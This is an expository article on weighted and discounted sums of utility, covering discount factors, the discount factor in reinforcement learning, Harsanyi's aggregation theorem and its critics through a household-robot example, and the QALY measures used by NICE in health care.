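# Weighted and discounted sums of utility across people and time

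## The double sum and its parts

A weighted and discounted sum of utility ranks outcomes that affect several people over time. One takes a number for how well each person fares in each period, multiplies it by a weight for the person and a discount factor for the delay, and adds up the results. The outcome with the highest total ranks first. Welfare economists use such sums to judge policies, such as whether to pay now for a milder climate later. Philosophers dispute the assumptions behind adding utilities this way. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, researchers use the same kind of sum to define the agent's goal, sometimes on behalf of more than one person.

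Written out, the double sum is

W = Σ_i w_i Σ_t γ^t u_i(t)

In the double sum, u_i(t) is the utility of person i in period t. Some authors use "utility" to mean how good a situation is for the person, while others use it to mean how strongly the person prefers it. These can differ, since a smoker may prefer the cigarette that harms him. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies utility once for each period of delay. At γ = 0.9, a unit of utility counts for 0.9 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three. Delay makes no difference if γ = 1, and only present utility counts if γ = 0. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) describe an agent with γ = 0 as "myopic".

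The inner sum, Σ_t, adds these discounted utilities over all periods to give one total per person. The welfare weight w_i then multiplies person i's total, and the outer sum, Σ_i, adds the weighted totals across people. Doubling every weight doubles W for every option and leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the ratios between the weights matter.

In *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the economists' debate, Greaves sets out the standard version in economics. It adds up the well-being of everyone alive at a given time, multiplies the total by a factor for that time, and then adds the results across times. Every person has weight 1. A finite sum is the same whether one adds over people or periods first, as long as the same γ applies to everyone.

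### Ann and Ben

Suppose a planner can give Ann 10 units of well-being now (option A) or give Ben 14 units two periods later (option B). With equal weights of 1 and γ = 0.9, option B scores 14 × 0.81 = 11.34, which is higher than option A's 10. If γ is 0.8 instead, option B scores 14 × 0.64 = 8.96, so option A ranks higher. Option A also ranks higher if γ stays at 0.9 and the planner halves Ben's weight, because option B then scores 5.67.

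A low weight on a person and a low discount factor can have the same effect on the planner's choice. With Ann's weight at 1, the planner picks B whenever Ben's weight times γ² exceeds 10/14, or about 0.71. Someone who sees only that the planner picked A cannot tell whether the planner cares less about Ben or less about the future.

Changing the delay shows whether a planner chose Ann because of a low γ or because of a lower weight on Ben. If Ben's 14 units are available now, a planner with equal weights and a low γ switches to Ben, while a planner who has halved Ben's weight counts them as 7 and stays with Ann.

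### Rates, factors and horizons

Economists usually state a yearly rate where computer scientists state a factor, γ. The rate of pure time preference, δ, is the yearly rate at which utility itself counts for less because it comes later, and γ = 1/(1+δ). A patient planner therefore has a low rate and a high factor. However, some texts on reinforcement learning, including the Rose-Hulman slides, call γ the "discount rate".

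Rates that look close together end up far apart over a century:

| δ per year | γ | Weight on utility 100 years ahead | 1/(1−γ), in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9990 | 0.90 | 1,001 |
| 1.5% | 0.9852 | 0.23 | 68 |
| 3.5% | 0.9662 | 0.03 | 30 |

The last column gives the effective horizon, a rough measure of how far ahead utility still adds much to a discounted sum. It equals the discounted total, S, of an endless stream of one unit per period. After the first unit, the rest is the same stream delayed by one period, so it is worth γS. Therefore S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1−γ). *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the example of γ = 0.9, where the total is 10, as much as ten undiscounted periods.

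At γ = 0.9 the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is ten periods, but later periods still add to the sum. The first ten periods of a constant stream make up only about 65% of its total, and it takes 44 periods before the remainder drops below 1%. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) therefore uses a stricter definition, in which the effective horizon is the number of steps after which cutting off the sum changes it by no more than a chosen tolerance. The looser 1/(1−γ) is easier to use, and the table allows a quick check on it for a constant stream. The share of the total that falls after year 100 equals the weight on year 100, which is about 3% at δ = 3.5%.

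*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) traces discounting in biology, economics and machine learning to three broad origins: impatience, the hazard that one will not be there to collect a later reward (or that the reward will have spoiled), and a standard of value that shifts over time, as money does under inflation. The hazard gives a more concrete way to read the horizon. If a process has a 10% chance of ending after each period, it survives each one with probability γ = 0.9, and the expected number of periods is 10. The same γ can therefore express either a view about what the future is worth or an estimate of how likely it is to arrive, and one cannot tell which from the number alone.

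### Discounting utility and discounting goods

The discount rate so far, δ, has applied to utility. Most discount rates in public debate apply to goods or money, and this consumption discount rate, r, can be positive even when δ is zero.

Greaves defines the matching factor as the amount of consumption a society would give up today to gain one unit at a later date. Suppose incomes grow by 2% a year, so that they double in about 35 years, and an extra dollar does half as much good for a person who is twice as rich. A dollar 35 years from now then counts for half a dollar today, even though the planner gives later well-being the same weight as present well-being. Here r is about 2% and δ is 0. The Ramsey rule, which climate economists use to set r, adds δ to the effect of rising incomes.

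The economist Irving Fisher separated pure time preference from other reasons for preferring earlier consumption. As Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) explain in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, he plotted this year's consumption on one axis and next year's on the other. A person's willingness to trade one for the other depends partly on which year is leaner. On the diagonal, consumption is equal in both years, so any remaining preference for the earlier year is pure time preference. The paper uses "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including uncertainty, and "time preference" only for the narrower, pure preference. The distinction is useful because a person can reject pure time preference and still discount money quite steeply.

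### Where the form comes from

Early writers on saving did not use a single discount rate. In 1834 the Scottish economist John Rae explained saving by several motives, including concern for one's heirs, self-restraint and the uncertainty of life. He thought sailors and soldiers were spendthrifts because their lives were so uncertain. Paul Samuelson combined all these motives into one parameter in a five-page article of 1937, which introduced what economists call the discounted-utility model.

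*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson was originally looking for a way to measure utility from behaviour. Ordinary purchases reveal only which bundle of goods a person ranks higher, not by how much. So Samuelson imagined giving someone a sum of money to spend over a period at a known interest rate. If the person maximises a discounted sum of utilities, an observer can infer the shape of the utility curve from the pattern of spending. The same experiment reveals the discount rate, which is the interest rate at which the person would spend evenly.

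Samuelson knew that everything depended on that "if". He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, and he disavowed any link between his utility and welfare. Economists adopted the model anyway, both to describe behaviour and as a standard for public policy. Frederick and his co-authors attribute this largely to the model's simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest. They add that researchers have since found that virtually every one of its assumptions fails to describe behaviour in at least some situations.

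Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, derived the discounted sum from conditions on preferences. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, state the two most important conditions, independence and stationarity. Independence means that how a person trades off today against tomorrow does not depend on what comes after tomorrow. Stationarity means that if two plans begin with the same first period, deleting that period and moving everything else up by one does not change their ranking. Under stationarity, someone who is indifferent between 1,000 euros today and 1,100 in a year is also indifferent between 1,000 euros in five years and 1,100 in six.

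Roughly, independence makes the value of a plan a sum of separate terms, one for each period. Stationarity then requires the sum from period two onwards to rank plans in the same way as the sum from period one onwards. This can hold only if each period's term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number, γ. For endless plans γ must be below 1, so the conditions imply impatience. The flaw in Koopmans's original proof was that his conditions implicitly required utility to have an upper and a lower limit. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker fixed this by restricting which plans the person has to rank and by requiring that a sufficiently remote future not reverse a preference.

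In their version, preferences over whole streams of outcomes determine γ uniquely, but preferences over single dated rewards do not. If every (positive) utility is squared and γ is squared as well, the ranking of rewards stays the same, even though the discount factor has changed, for example from 0.9 to 0.81. A person's choices between one payment now and one payment later therefore do not, by themselves, reveal how much that person discounts utility.

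Reinforcement learning uses the same expression for different reasons. The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which an agent's actions move it between states and the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent receives a reward at each step, and its task is to maximise the expected value of the discounted sum of rewards, called the return. Discounting is computationally useful because, if rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the sum is finite even when the task never ends, so researchers can compare the totals for any two courses of action.

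A γ below 1 also lets the algorithms converge. Many of them estimate the value of a state by the Bellman equation, which sets that value equal to the highest available total of immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. An algorithm starts with a guess for every state and applies the equation repeatedly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this update is a contraction when γ < 1, meaning that if the guesses are off by at most some amount, one round of exact updates leaves them off by at most γ times that amount. The error bound falls below 1% of its starting size after 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and after 459 at γ = 0.99, so giving future rewards more weight takes more computing time.

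It is therefore debatable how far γ describes what anyone wants. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats it as part of the objective, but notes that tasks with a fixed end don't need discounting. Tannira and Bettencourt find that researchers in the field mostly choose it for convenience. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents built on neural networks generally perform more stably with a lower γ, even when the real objective has no discounting. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) describes a broader difference in practice behind this, with economists concentrating on estimating the objective from data and engineers typically taking it as given and working on computing the best policy.

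A γ chosen for convenience still changes what the agent does, sometimes in an unexpected direction. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which one branch yields a reward of 10 immediately and the other yields 0, then 50, then −50, for a discounted total of 50γ − 50γ². The second branch wins only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range the 50 is discounted too heavily, and above it the later loss cancels too much of the gain.

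Samuelson's spender, Koopmans's planner and the standard learning agent are each a single decision-maker. In AI research, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) also starts from one coherent set of preferences, and works out which conditions on them allow a goal to be expressed as a cumulative sum of rewards. Those conditions permit a discount factor that varies with what has just happened, so the constant γ is a special case. Nothing in this literature justifies the outer sum over people, which needs a separate argument. The best known is Harsanyi's theorem, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from conditions on how a group's preferences relate to those of its members.

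### What the addition takes for granted

Anyone who ranks outcomes by W first assumes that utility is what economists call cardinal, meaning that the sizes of differences in utility are meaningful, not just the order of situations. This is necessary because the sum lets a gain in one place offset a loss in another. The usual comparison is temperature in Celsius, where the zero point and unit are conventions, but it makes sense to ask whether one rise is twice as large as another.

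The sum also requires comparisons between people, which are harder. In *On Measuring Utility*, Gabor and James (1979) defend the idea that one person's utility might be measurable, but deny that anyone could measure differences between the satisfactions of different people. They write that a notion of community welfare free of value judgments belongs to the "realm of phantasy".

Suppose someone records Ben's well-being in units half the size. His 14 becomes 28, and at γ = 0.9 option B scores 22.68 instead of 11.34. Halving his weight restores the original score. So a weight of one half may express the value judgment that Ben matters less, or it may only correct for his scale. Nobody can tell which without first settling how one of Ann's units compares with one of Ben's.

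When utilities are added across people with equal weights in the same period, the total is the same whether one person gets 10 and another gets nothing or each gets 5. Egalitarians object that how people fare relative to one another also matters, and Greaves notes that on their view no sum that assesses each person separately can capture the value of an outcome. Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, can still add across people, but they first transform each person's well-being with a function that rises more slowly at higher levels.

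Across periods, the sum rules out any preference for the shape of a life. A steady life and one with sharp ups and downs rank equally if their discounted totals are the same. In the usual economic version, utility in a period depends only on what one consumes in that period. Frederick and his co-authors point out that a person's preference between Italian and Thai food tonight then cannot depend on what she ate last night. They also quote Samuelson's own admission that the wine he drank yesterday affects his choice between wine and milk today. Becker and Boyd, who survey models without this restriction, say that economists set aside the question of plausibility because adding period by period made the mathematics simple. That simplicity is a decent reason to start with the form, but a weaker reason to trust its results when habit, memory or recovery matters a good deal.

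### When the people are generations

In the example of Ann and Ben, one could tell a low weight from a low discount factor by moving Ben's benefit to the present. This is impossible with generations that each live for exactly one period, because generation t has utility only in period t. The double sum then reduces to Σ_t w_t γ^t u_t, where the weight and discount factor appear only as a product. Equal weights with γ = 0.9 give successive generations combined weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. Weights that fall by a tenth each generation with γ = 1 give the same sequence, so no choice between policies could distinguish the two cases.

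When each generation lives for one period, discounting the future at 3.5% a year ranks outcomes the same way as counting people born a century from now at 3% of our own weight. The first description sounds like accounting, but it has the same implications for whose interests matter. Some defenders of a positive δ accept the second description. Greaves reports their argument that favouring nearer generations is a permissible partiality, much like favouring one's family over strangers. Whether it is permissible is the central question in the dispute over pure time preference.

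Real lives overlap and last longer than one period, so γ and w_i again have different effects. A γ below 1 reduces the weight of later generations, but it also reduces the weight of a living person's old age relative to her youth. Lower welfare weights for the unborn reduce only the weight of later generations. A planner who wants to favour people now alive, but sees no reason to care less about a woman's eighties than her thirties, should leave γ at 1 and express the whole preference through w_i, where others can see it.

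## Weights on persons when one robot serves two people

When an agent compares outcomes at a single time, the discount factor drops out and the double sum reduces to Σ_i w_i u_i. Suppose a household robot acts for Alice and Bob and has time for only one chore this afternoon. Utility here means how strongly each person prefers an outcome when considering only their own interests.

| Chore | Alice | Bob | Total, equal weights | Total, Bob's weight doubled |
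|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Y | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

If the robot does X rather than Y, Alice gains 4 units of utility and Bob loses 3. With equal weights the robot picks X, but it switches to Y once Bob's weight exceeds 4/3 of Alice's.

As with Ben's well-being, recording Bob's utilities in units half the size, as 2 and 8, has the same effect as doubling his weight. A weight on Bob therefore means nothing until someone has fixed his unit of utility relative to Alice's. His zero point doesn't affect the ranking, since recording his utilities as 101 and 104 instead of 1 and 4 raises both totals by 100.

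### Utilities from gambles

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive numerical utilities from a person's preferences between gambles. We can give Alice's worst possible chore a utility of 0 and her best a utility of 10. Chore X then has a utility of 6 if she is indifferent between X for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best chore and a 40% chance of the worst.

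The method works if Alice's preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: she can rank any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if she ranks one gamble at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, she ranks the first at least as high as the third.
- Continuity: for any outcome between her best and her worst, some mix of the best and worst is exactly as good.
- Independence: if she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it after someone mixes the same chance of a third gamble into both.

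Alice then ranks gambles by their expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability. The end points of 0 and 10 are arbitrary, and 0 and 20 would represent her preferences equally well. Her choices between gambles determine only the relative sizes of the differences on her own scale, and Bob's do the same for his. No choice that either makes for themselves shows how many of her units equal one of his.

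### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, applied the axioms to groups. In terms of the robot, he assumed that Alice's preferences, Bob's preferences and the robot's ranking on their behalf all satisfy the axioms. He added a weak condition called Pareto indifference, which says that if Alice and Bob are both indifferent between two gambles, so is the robot. It follows that the robot ranks gambles by a weighted sum of their utilities, w_A u_A + w_B u_B.

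The proof by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, needs little more than a coin. Write V(6, 1) for the robot's utility when Alice gets 6 and Bob gets 1, and set V(0, 0) to 0. Now compare two gambles on a fair coin:

- Together: heads gives Alice 6 and Bob 1, and tails gives both of them 0.
- Apart: heads gives Alice 6 and Bob 0, and tails gives Alice 0 and Bob 1.

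Alice has an even chance of 6 in both gambles, and Bob has an even chance of 1 in both. Each is indifferent between the gambles, so the robot must be too. Since the robot ranks gambles by expected utility, ½V(6, 1) = ½V(6, 0) + ½V(0, 1). Multiplying by two gives V(6, 1) = V(6, 0) + V(0, 1), which is a term for Alice plus a term for Bob.

Alice's part must also be proportional to her utility. She is indifferent between 6 for certain and a 60% chance of 10, and Bob gets 0 either way, so V(6, 0) = 0.6 × V(10, 0). Her part is therefore 6w_A, where w_A = V(10, 0)/10. The same steps show that Bob's part is w_B, so V(6, 1) = 6w_A + w_B.

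This version needs outcomes that may not exist, such as one that is best for Alice and worst for Bob. *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives a short proof that works for any finite set of outcomes. It represents the utilities that Alice, Bob and the robot each assign to the outcomes as three vectors. If the robot's vector were not a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's vectors plus a constant, one could shift a little probability between outcomes so that the robot's expected utility changed while Alice's and Bob's did not. The robot would then prefer one gamble to another even though Alice and Bob were both indifferent between them, which Pareto indifference rules out.

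Pareto indifference doesn't make the weights positive. Hänni points out that a group whose utility is minus the sum of its members' utilities also satisfies it. A robot with this utility would pick Y over X, because −6 is higher than −7, and would generally work against both owners. A stronger condition is that the robot never ranks an option lower when both owners rank it at least as high. This excludes negative weights but lets the robot ignore Bob. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, get positive weights from strict Pareto, which requires the robot to prefer an option whenever one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative.

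Even strict Pareto doesn't determine the size of the weights. A robot can satisfy every premise with weights of 1 and 1 or with weights of 1 and 1,000. Mongin and Pivato credit Harsanyi with seeing in 1955 that each observer would have a personal set of weights. If Alice and Bob have identical utilities, we can't infer the two weights even from the robot's complete ranking, because only their sum affects its choices. The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, and it doesn't hold when people's beliefs differ.

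### Equal weights

Utilitarianism requires that both people's utilities be measured on comparable scales and given equal weights. If the scales are comparable, impartiality is enough to make the weights equal. An impartial robot is indifferent between the utilities (6, 1) and (1, 6) for persons A and B, so 6w_A + w_B = w_A + 6w_B, which holds only if w_A = w_B.

Harsanyi's premises don't supply the comparable scales. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that one can always choose units with the weights built in, so that the formula becomes a plain sum. But this works just as well for a robot that gives Bob a thousandth of Alice's weight, if we divide Bob's utilities by a thousand. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi on other points but accepts that he established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

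One way to compare the scales is to set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. If X and Y are the only outcomes, X scores 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob, Y scores the reverse, and the chores tie. Now add chore Z, which gives Alice 0 and Bob 1 on the original scales. Z is worse than X for Alice and no better for Bob, so the robot has no reason to do it. But adding Z widens Alice's range, so Y now scores 1/3 for her and 4/3 in total, and Y beats X. Setting the scales by every conceivable outcome, rather than only those currently available, would remove this instability, but a person with one extreme fear would then have little influence on ordinary chores.

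In Harsanyi's other argument, an observer chooses as if they had an equal chance of being Alice or Bob, including having that person's preferences. The expected utility is 3.5 for X and 3 for Y. John Rawls rejected both the equal probabilities and the use of expected utility. He thought the observer should choose the option with the better worst position, which is Y because its lower number is 2 and X's is 1. The observer also needs to compare being Alice with being Bob before using the numbers. Mongin and Pivato add that someone who has set aside all their own preferences may no longer be a definite person with a judgment to give.

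Many economists conclude that comparisons of utility between people have no place in their subject. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends them, partly with Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. If the smallest improvement that a person can notice counts as one unit for everybody, Alice's and Bob's scales have a common unit. This is a substantive ethical assumption, because it gives more weight to a person who notices finer differences. Health economists, who have to compare patients, choose a scale by convention.

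### Partial weights

Once the scales are comparable, unequal weights express partiality. Let w_ij be how much person i cares about person j, so that person i ranks outcomes by W_i = Σ_j w_ij u_j. Each row of the resulting matrix describes one person's concern for everyone. Suppose that Alice cares about Bob almost as much as about herself, while Bob cares only about himself:

| Who ranks | Weight on Alice | Weight on Bob | X | Y |
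|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

An impartial person gives everyone equal weight. A parent gives more weight to her children, and a lawyer, at work, gives more to her clients. A generation that favours itself over later ones also weights people unequally. Any row with only positive weights is consistent with Harsanyi's premises, including strict Pareto. Bob's row violates strict Pareto because he is indifferent to a change that benefits Alice alone.

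The robot's designer must decide whether the robot should add the utilities u_A and u_B or the considered rankings W_A and W_B. Adding the utilities gives 7 for X and 6 for Y. Adding the considered rankings gives 7.8 for X and 9.2 for Y, because Bob's interests count 1.8 times, once through Bob and 0.8 times through Alice. Alice's generosity therefore leads the robot to choose Y, although she prefers X even after taking Bob into account. Hänni thinks there are reasons to accept the Pareto condition only when people's preferences concern their own welfare, and this kind of double counting is a good reason. A robot that Bob alone has hired may still favour him, but the extra weight should come from the robot's own row.

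### Sen and Weymark's objection

Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that Harsanyi's theorem has little to do with utilitarianism, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. Utilitarians add up welfare, meaning how good things are for people, but Harsanyi's utilities come from preferences between gambles, which also depend on attitudes to risk.

Suppose Alice loves to gamble. On a welfare scale from 0 for her worst chore to 10 for her best, X gives her 8 and Y gives her 6. Her von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are still 6 and 2, because she would accept a 60% chance of the best chore in place of X. If Bob's welfare equals his utility, total welfare is 9 for X and 10 for Y. A robot that maximises total welfare picks Y, while one that maximises total von Neumann–Morgenstern utility picks X.

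Weymark's version is more technical. Squaring all of Alice's (positive) utilities preserves the order of her preferences, including those between gambles. A gamble's value is then no longer the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values, but the axioms don't imply that numbers with that property measure welfare. If the squares replace the original utilities, the group's formula is no longer a plain weighted sum.

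Harsanyi thought that Sen was arguing about terminology. If a society should choose by maximising a weighted sum of these utilities, he saw no gain in refusing to call them welfare. Greaves defends the same conclusion better. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not pick out one exact way of measuring how much better one situation is than another, so Harsanyi made a vague doctrine precise rather than confusing two quantities. She holds the historical claim about the word only tentatively. The gambler is a test case for it, because a friend who says that Alice takes bad risks seems to be comparing gains and losses without using her gambles to measure them. On Greaves's account, the friend has no exact quantity in mind.

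Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, accept Sen's independent measure of welfare. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks outcomes without risk by total welfare, and assume that this ranking extends to gambles in a way that satisfies the axioms and the Pareto condition. If outcomes are varied enough, the welfare numbers must then be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. This is because welfare and utility have to yield the same trade-offs between people, and two sums can agree on all such trade-offs only if each person's utility is a linear function of that person's welfare. Any other observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must therefore use a weighted sum of the same numbers.

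If Alice could swap X for a gamble with a 61% chance of her best chore and a 39% chance of her worst, with Bob unaffected, she would take it. A robot that maximises expected total welfare would keep X, because the gamble has an expected welfare of 6.1 and X has 8. A critic who distinguishes welfare from utility must therefore either sometimes overrule people about risks that affect only themselves or give up the axioms for the group. Overruling Alice may be right in some cases, but it is a substantial ethical commitment. Mongin and Pivato find that the critics have shown only that these utilities might not measure welfare, and that they would need a separate argument to show that the utilities do not.

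### Diamond's coin

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that a group's ranking should satisfy the axioms. Suppose the robot has one slice of cake, worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. It can give the slice to Alice or flip a fair coin for it. With equal weights, the expected total is the same either way, so the robot is indifferent. Diamond thought the coin flip was better because it gives Bob a "fair shake". If Alice's weight is even slightly higher than Bob's, the expected weighted total is higher if the robot gives her the slice outright.

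If the robot is indifferent between Alice having the cake and Bob having it, the independence axiom implies that any lottery between these outcomes is equally good. Many people share Diamond's preference for a lottery, which violates this axiom. Mongin and Pivato cite Mark Machina's example of a mother with one present and two children, who would rather draw lots than hand the present to one of them.

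Harsanyi replied that a social observer should meet ordinary standards of rationality. Sen answered that this assumes the point in dispute, because the coin example tests whether those standards fit social choices. Harsanyi also argued that Bob had already had a fair chance in the "great lottery of life", which decided who would be Alice and who would be Bob. Mongin and Pivato think this argument is more sophisticated, but they note that a defender of the coin can apply different rules to lotteries over identities and lotteries over outcomes. It is also hard to see how a lottery that never took place could console Bob for not getting the cake.

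A stronger argument against Diamond doesn't need the independence axiom. Whichever way the coin lands, one person gets the cake and the other does not, and an impartial robot ranks both results equal to giving Alice the cake. Statewise dominance is the principle that a plan must rank at least as high as another if it does at least as well however chance turns out. It follows that tossing the coin is no better than simply giving Alice the cake. Someone who prefers the coin toss must reject this principle, which is much weaker than independence, or say that a fair draw is itself good for Alice and Bob. If being treated fairly is worth 0.1 to each, the coin toss scores 1.2, and a robot that maximizes the sum can prefer it. But the robot must then count how an outcome came about as part of the outcome.

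Egalitarians also disagree among themselves about chances and results. In the gambles used for Harsanyi's proof, Alice and Bob have the same prospects whether they win on the same side of the coin or on opposite sides. An egalitarian who cares about final results may prefer that they win or lose together, because tails then leaves them equal. That preference conflicts with Pareto indifference, so this egalitarian can reject the coin step of the proof.

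### The prioritarian sum

Prioritarians apply a concave function, such as the square root, to each person's welfare before adding. In *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, Adler (2025) treats prioritarianism and utilitarianism as two forms of welfarism, which ranks outcomes by individual well-being alone.

If the original chore numbers are comparable levels of welfare, then with square roots X scores 3.45 and Y scores 3.41, so X still ranks higher. With natural logarithms, which give more priority to the worse off, X scores 1.79 and Y scores 2.08. The zero point now matters too. If Bob starts 5 units higher, so that he has 6 under X and 9 under Y, X scores higher with logarithms. A prioritarian therefore needs to know how well off Bob is compared with Alice, as well as how their gains compare.

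Risk forces a further choice. Mongin and Pivato compare two gambles on a fair coin, here with square roots as the concave function:

| Gamble | Heads (Alice, Bob) | Tails (Alice, Bob) | Expected welfare of each | Sum of square roots, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 9, 81 | 81, 9 | 45 | 12 |
| Narrow | 25, 64 | 64, 25 | 44.5 | 13 |

An ex post prioritarian looks at results and picks the narrow gamble. If Alice and Bob care only about their expected welfare, they both prefer the wide gamble, so this choice violates the Pareto condition. The prioritarian can reply that the wide gamble will certainly leave somebody at 9, and that neither Alice nor Bob would choose it on that person's behalf. An ex ante prioritarian applies the square root to each person's expected welfare and picks the wide gamble, which respects their shared preference. But the narrow gamble has the better result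 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so this choice violates statewise dominance.

The difference affects public policy. Mongin and Pivato report Adler and Chris Sanchirico's observation that attention to results typically justifies spending more on risks, such as terrorist attacks, that threaten everyone slightly but end up harming a few people very badly.

The conflict with Harsanyi can also disappear. Suppose Alice and Bob are averse to risk, so that each one's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their welfare. Each then has an expected utility of 6 from the wide gamble and 6.5 from the narrow one, so both prefer the narrow one. Harsanyi's sum of utilities is then the same as the prioritarian's sum of square roots. Whether his theorem favours utilitarians over prioritarians therefore depends on the answer to Sen and Weymark.

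### A derivation from dominance

*Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) derives a sum of utilities without assuming that either individuals or the group maximise expected utility. Its result for a fixed population needs at least three people, so the example here adds a housemate, Carol, to Alice and Bob. The two main premises are statewise dominance for the group and stochastic dominance for individuals. When states are equally likely, individual stochastic dominance requires the group to rank one plan at least as high as another if each person's possible results under the two plans can be paired so that the first plan's result is never lower.

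Together these premises imply that the ranking of X and Y cannot depend on how Carol fares if she fares the same under both. Suppose it did, so that the robot ranked X higher when Carol has 5 and Y higher when she has 1. Let a fair coin decide which she has. By statewise dominance, the robot should prefer the plan of doing X when she has 5 and Y when she has 1 to the reverse plan. But under both plans, Alice has an even chance of 6 or 2, Bob has an even chance of 1 or 4, and Carol has an even chance of 5 or 1. By individual dominance, the plans are therefore equally good, which is a contradiction.

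From there, Gustafsson and colleagues use a theorem by Gérard Debreu to write the group's ranking of riskless outcomes as a sum of one function per person, then extend the sum to risk. They also require this ranking to be continuous and complete. A further condition, Compensation, requires that some change in one person's utility can always make up for any gains or losses to the others. This is a strong requirement, though some egalitarian views also satisfy it.

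The functions in the sum can be any that are continuous, increasing and unbounded. An impartiality condition makes them the same for everyone, and if that common function is concave, the result is prioritarian. The premises allow this because individual dominance doesn't rank the wide gamble (9 or 81) against the narrow one (25 or 64), since the wide gamble has a worse low outcome but a better high one. However, individual dominance requires indifference about whether Alice and Bob win together or apart, so egalitarians who care about results can still object. A second theorem, for populations that can vary in size, uses a weaker condition in place of individual dominance. This condition doesn't by itself settle the case of Alice and Bob, but the full set of premises still leads to a sum.

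Gustafsson and colleagues also reinterpret the states as periods of time. Their formula then becomes a sum over people and periods, as in W, and a weight on each period can represent pure time preference. In the undiscounted version, individual dominance is the premise that rules out any preference for the shape of a life.

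## Measuring each person's utility in health care

The household robot example used assumed numbers for Alice's and Bob's preferences. A health service comparing treatments has to measure people's preferences. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses a working version of the double sum to advise the National Health Service (NHS) on which new treatments to fund.

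NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health is one QALY, and a year in a state with a utility of 0.7 is 0.7 QALYs. Utility here means how good a state of health is, judged by the preferences of the general public. In the double sum, u_i(t) is the utility of patient i's state of health in year t.

To judge value for money, NICE divides a treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it provides. Suppose a drug costs £9,000 more per patient than existing care and raises utility from 0.6 to 0.7 for four years. Before discounting, the gain is 0.4 QALYs, so the drug costs £22,500 per QALY. NICE's usual limit was between £20,000 and £30,000 per QALY until April 2026, when it rose to between £25,000 and £35,000. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* (2025) describes the change as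 the first formal increase since NICE began in 1999.

### From a questionnaire to a number

Patients describe their health in a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five possible answers for each of these five areas, ranging from no problems to extreme problems, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states of health. A formula called a value set converts each state into a utility.

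The formula comes from interviews with the public. In *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,200 UK adults, mostly by video, about 102 of the states. They used time trade-off, in which people say how much of a life they would give up to spend the rest of it in full health. Suppose Dana is indifferent between living for ten years in severe pain and seven years in full health. The two lives are equally good for her, so if full health has a utility of 1 and severe pain has a utility of u, then 10u = 7 × 1 and u = 0.7.

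This calculation assumes that Dana would give up the same share of a longer or shorter life, so she would also accept 14 healthy years in place of 20 painful ones. NICE's manual lists this among the assumptions behind the QALY. Another assumption is that the value of time in one state doesn't depend on the states before or after it. This is the same restriction that rules out any preference for the shape of a life.

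For states that seem worse than death, the interviewer asks about ten years in full health followed by ten years in the state. If Dana thinks this is as good as six years in full health, then 10 + 10u = 6, so u = −0.4. If she would rather die at once than live through the twenty years, u is −1 or lower, and the method can't measure how much lower. Rowen and colleagues analysed the answers with a Tobit model, a type of regression designed for data with a cut-off like this.

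The regression also estimates values for the health states that nobody was asked about. In simplified form, it subtracts an amount from 1 for each problem. If moderate pain lowered utility by 0.10 and slight anxiety lowered it by 0.05, a patient with both would have a utility of 0.85.

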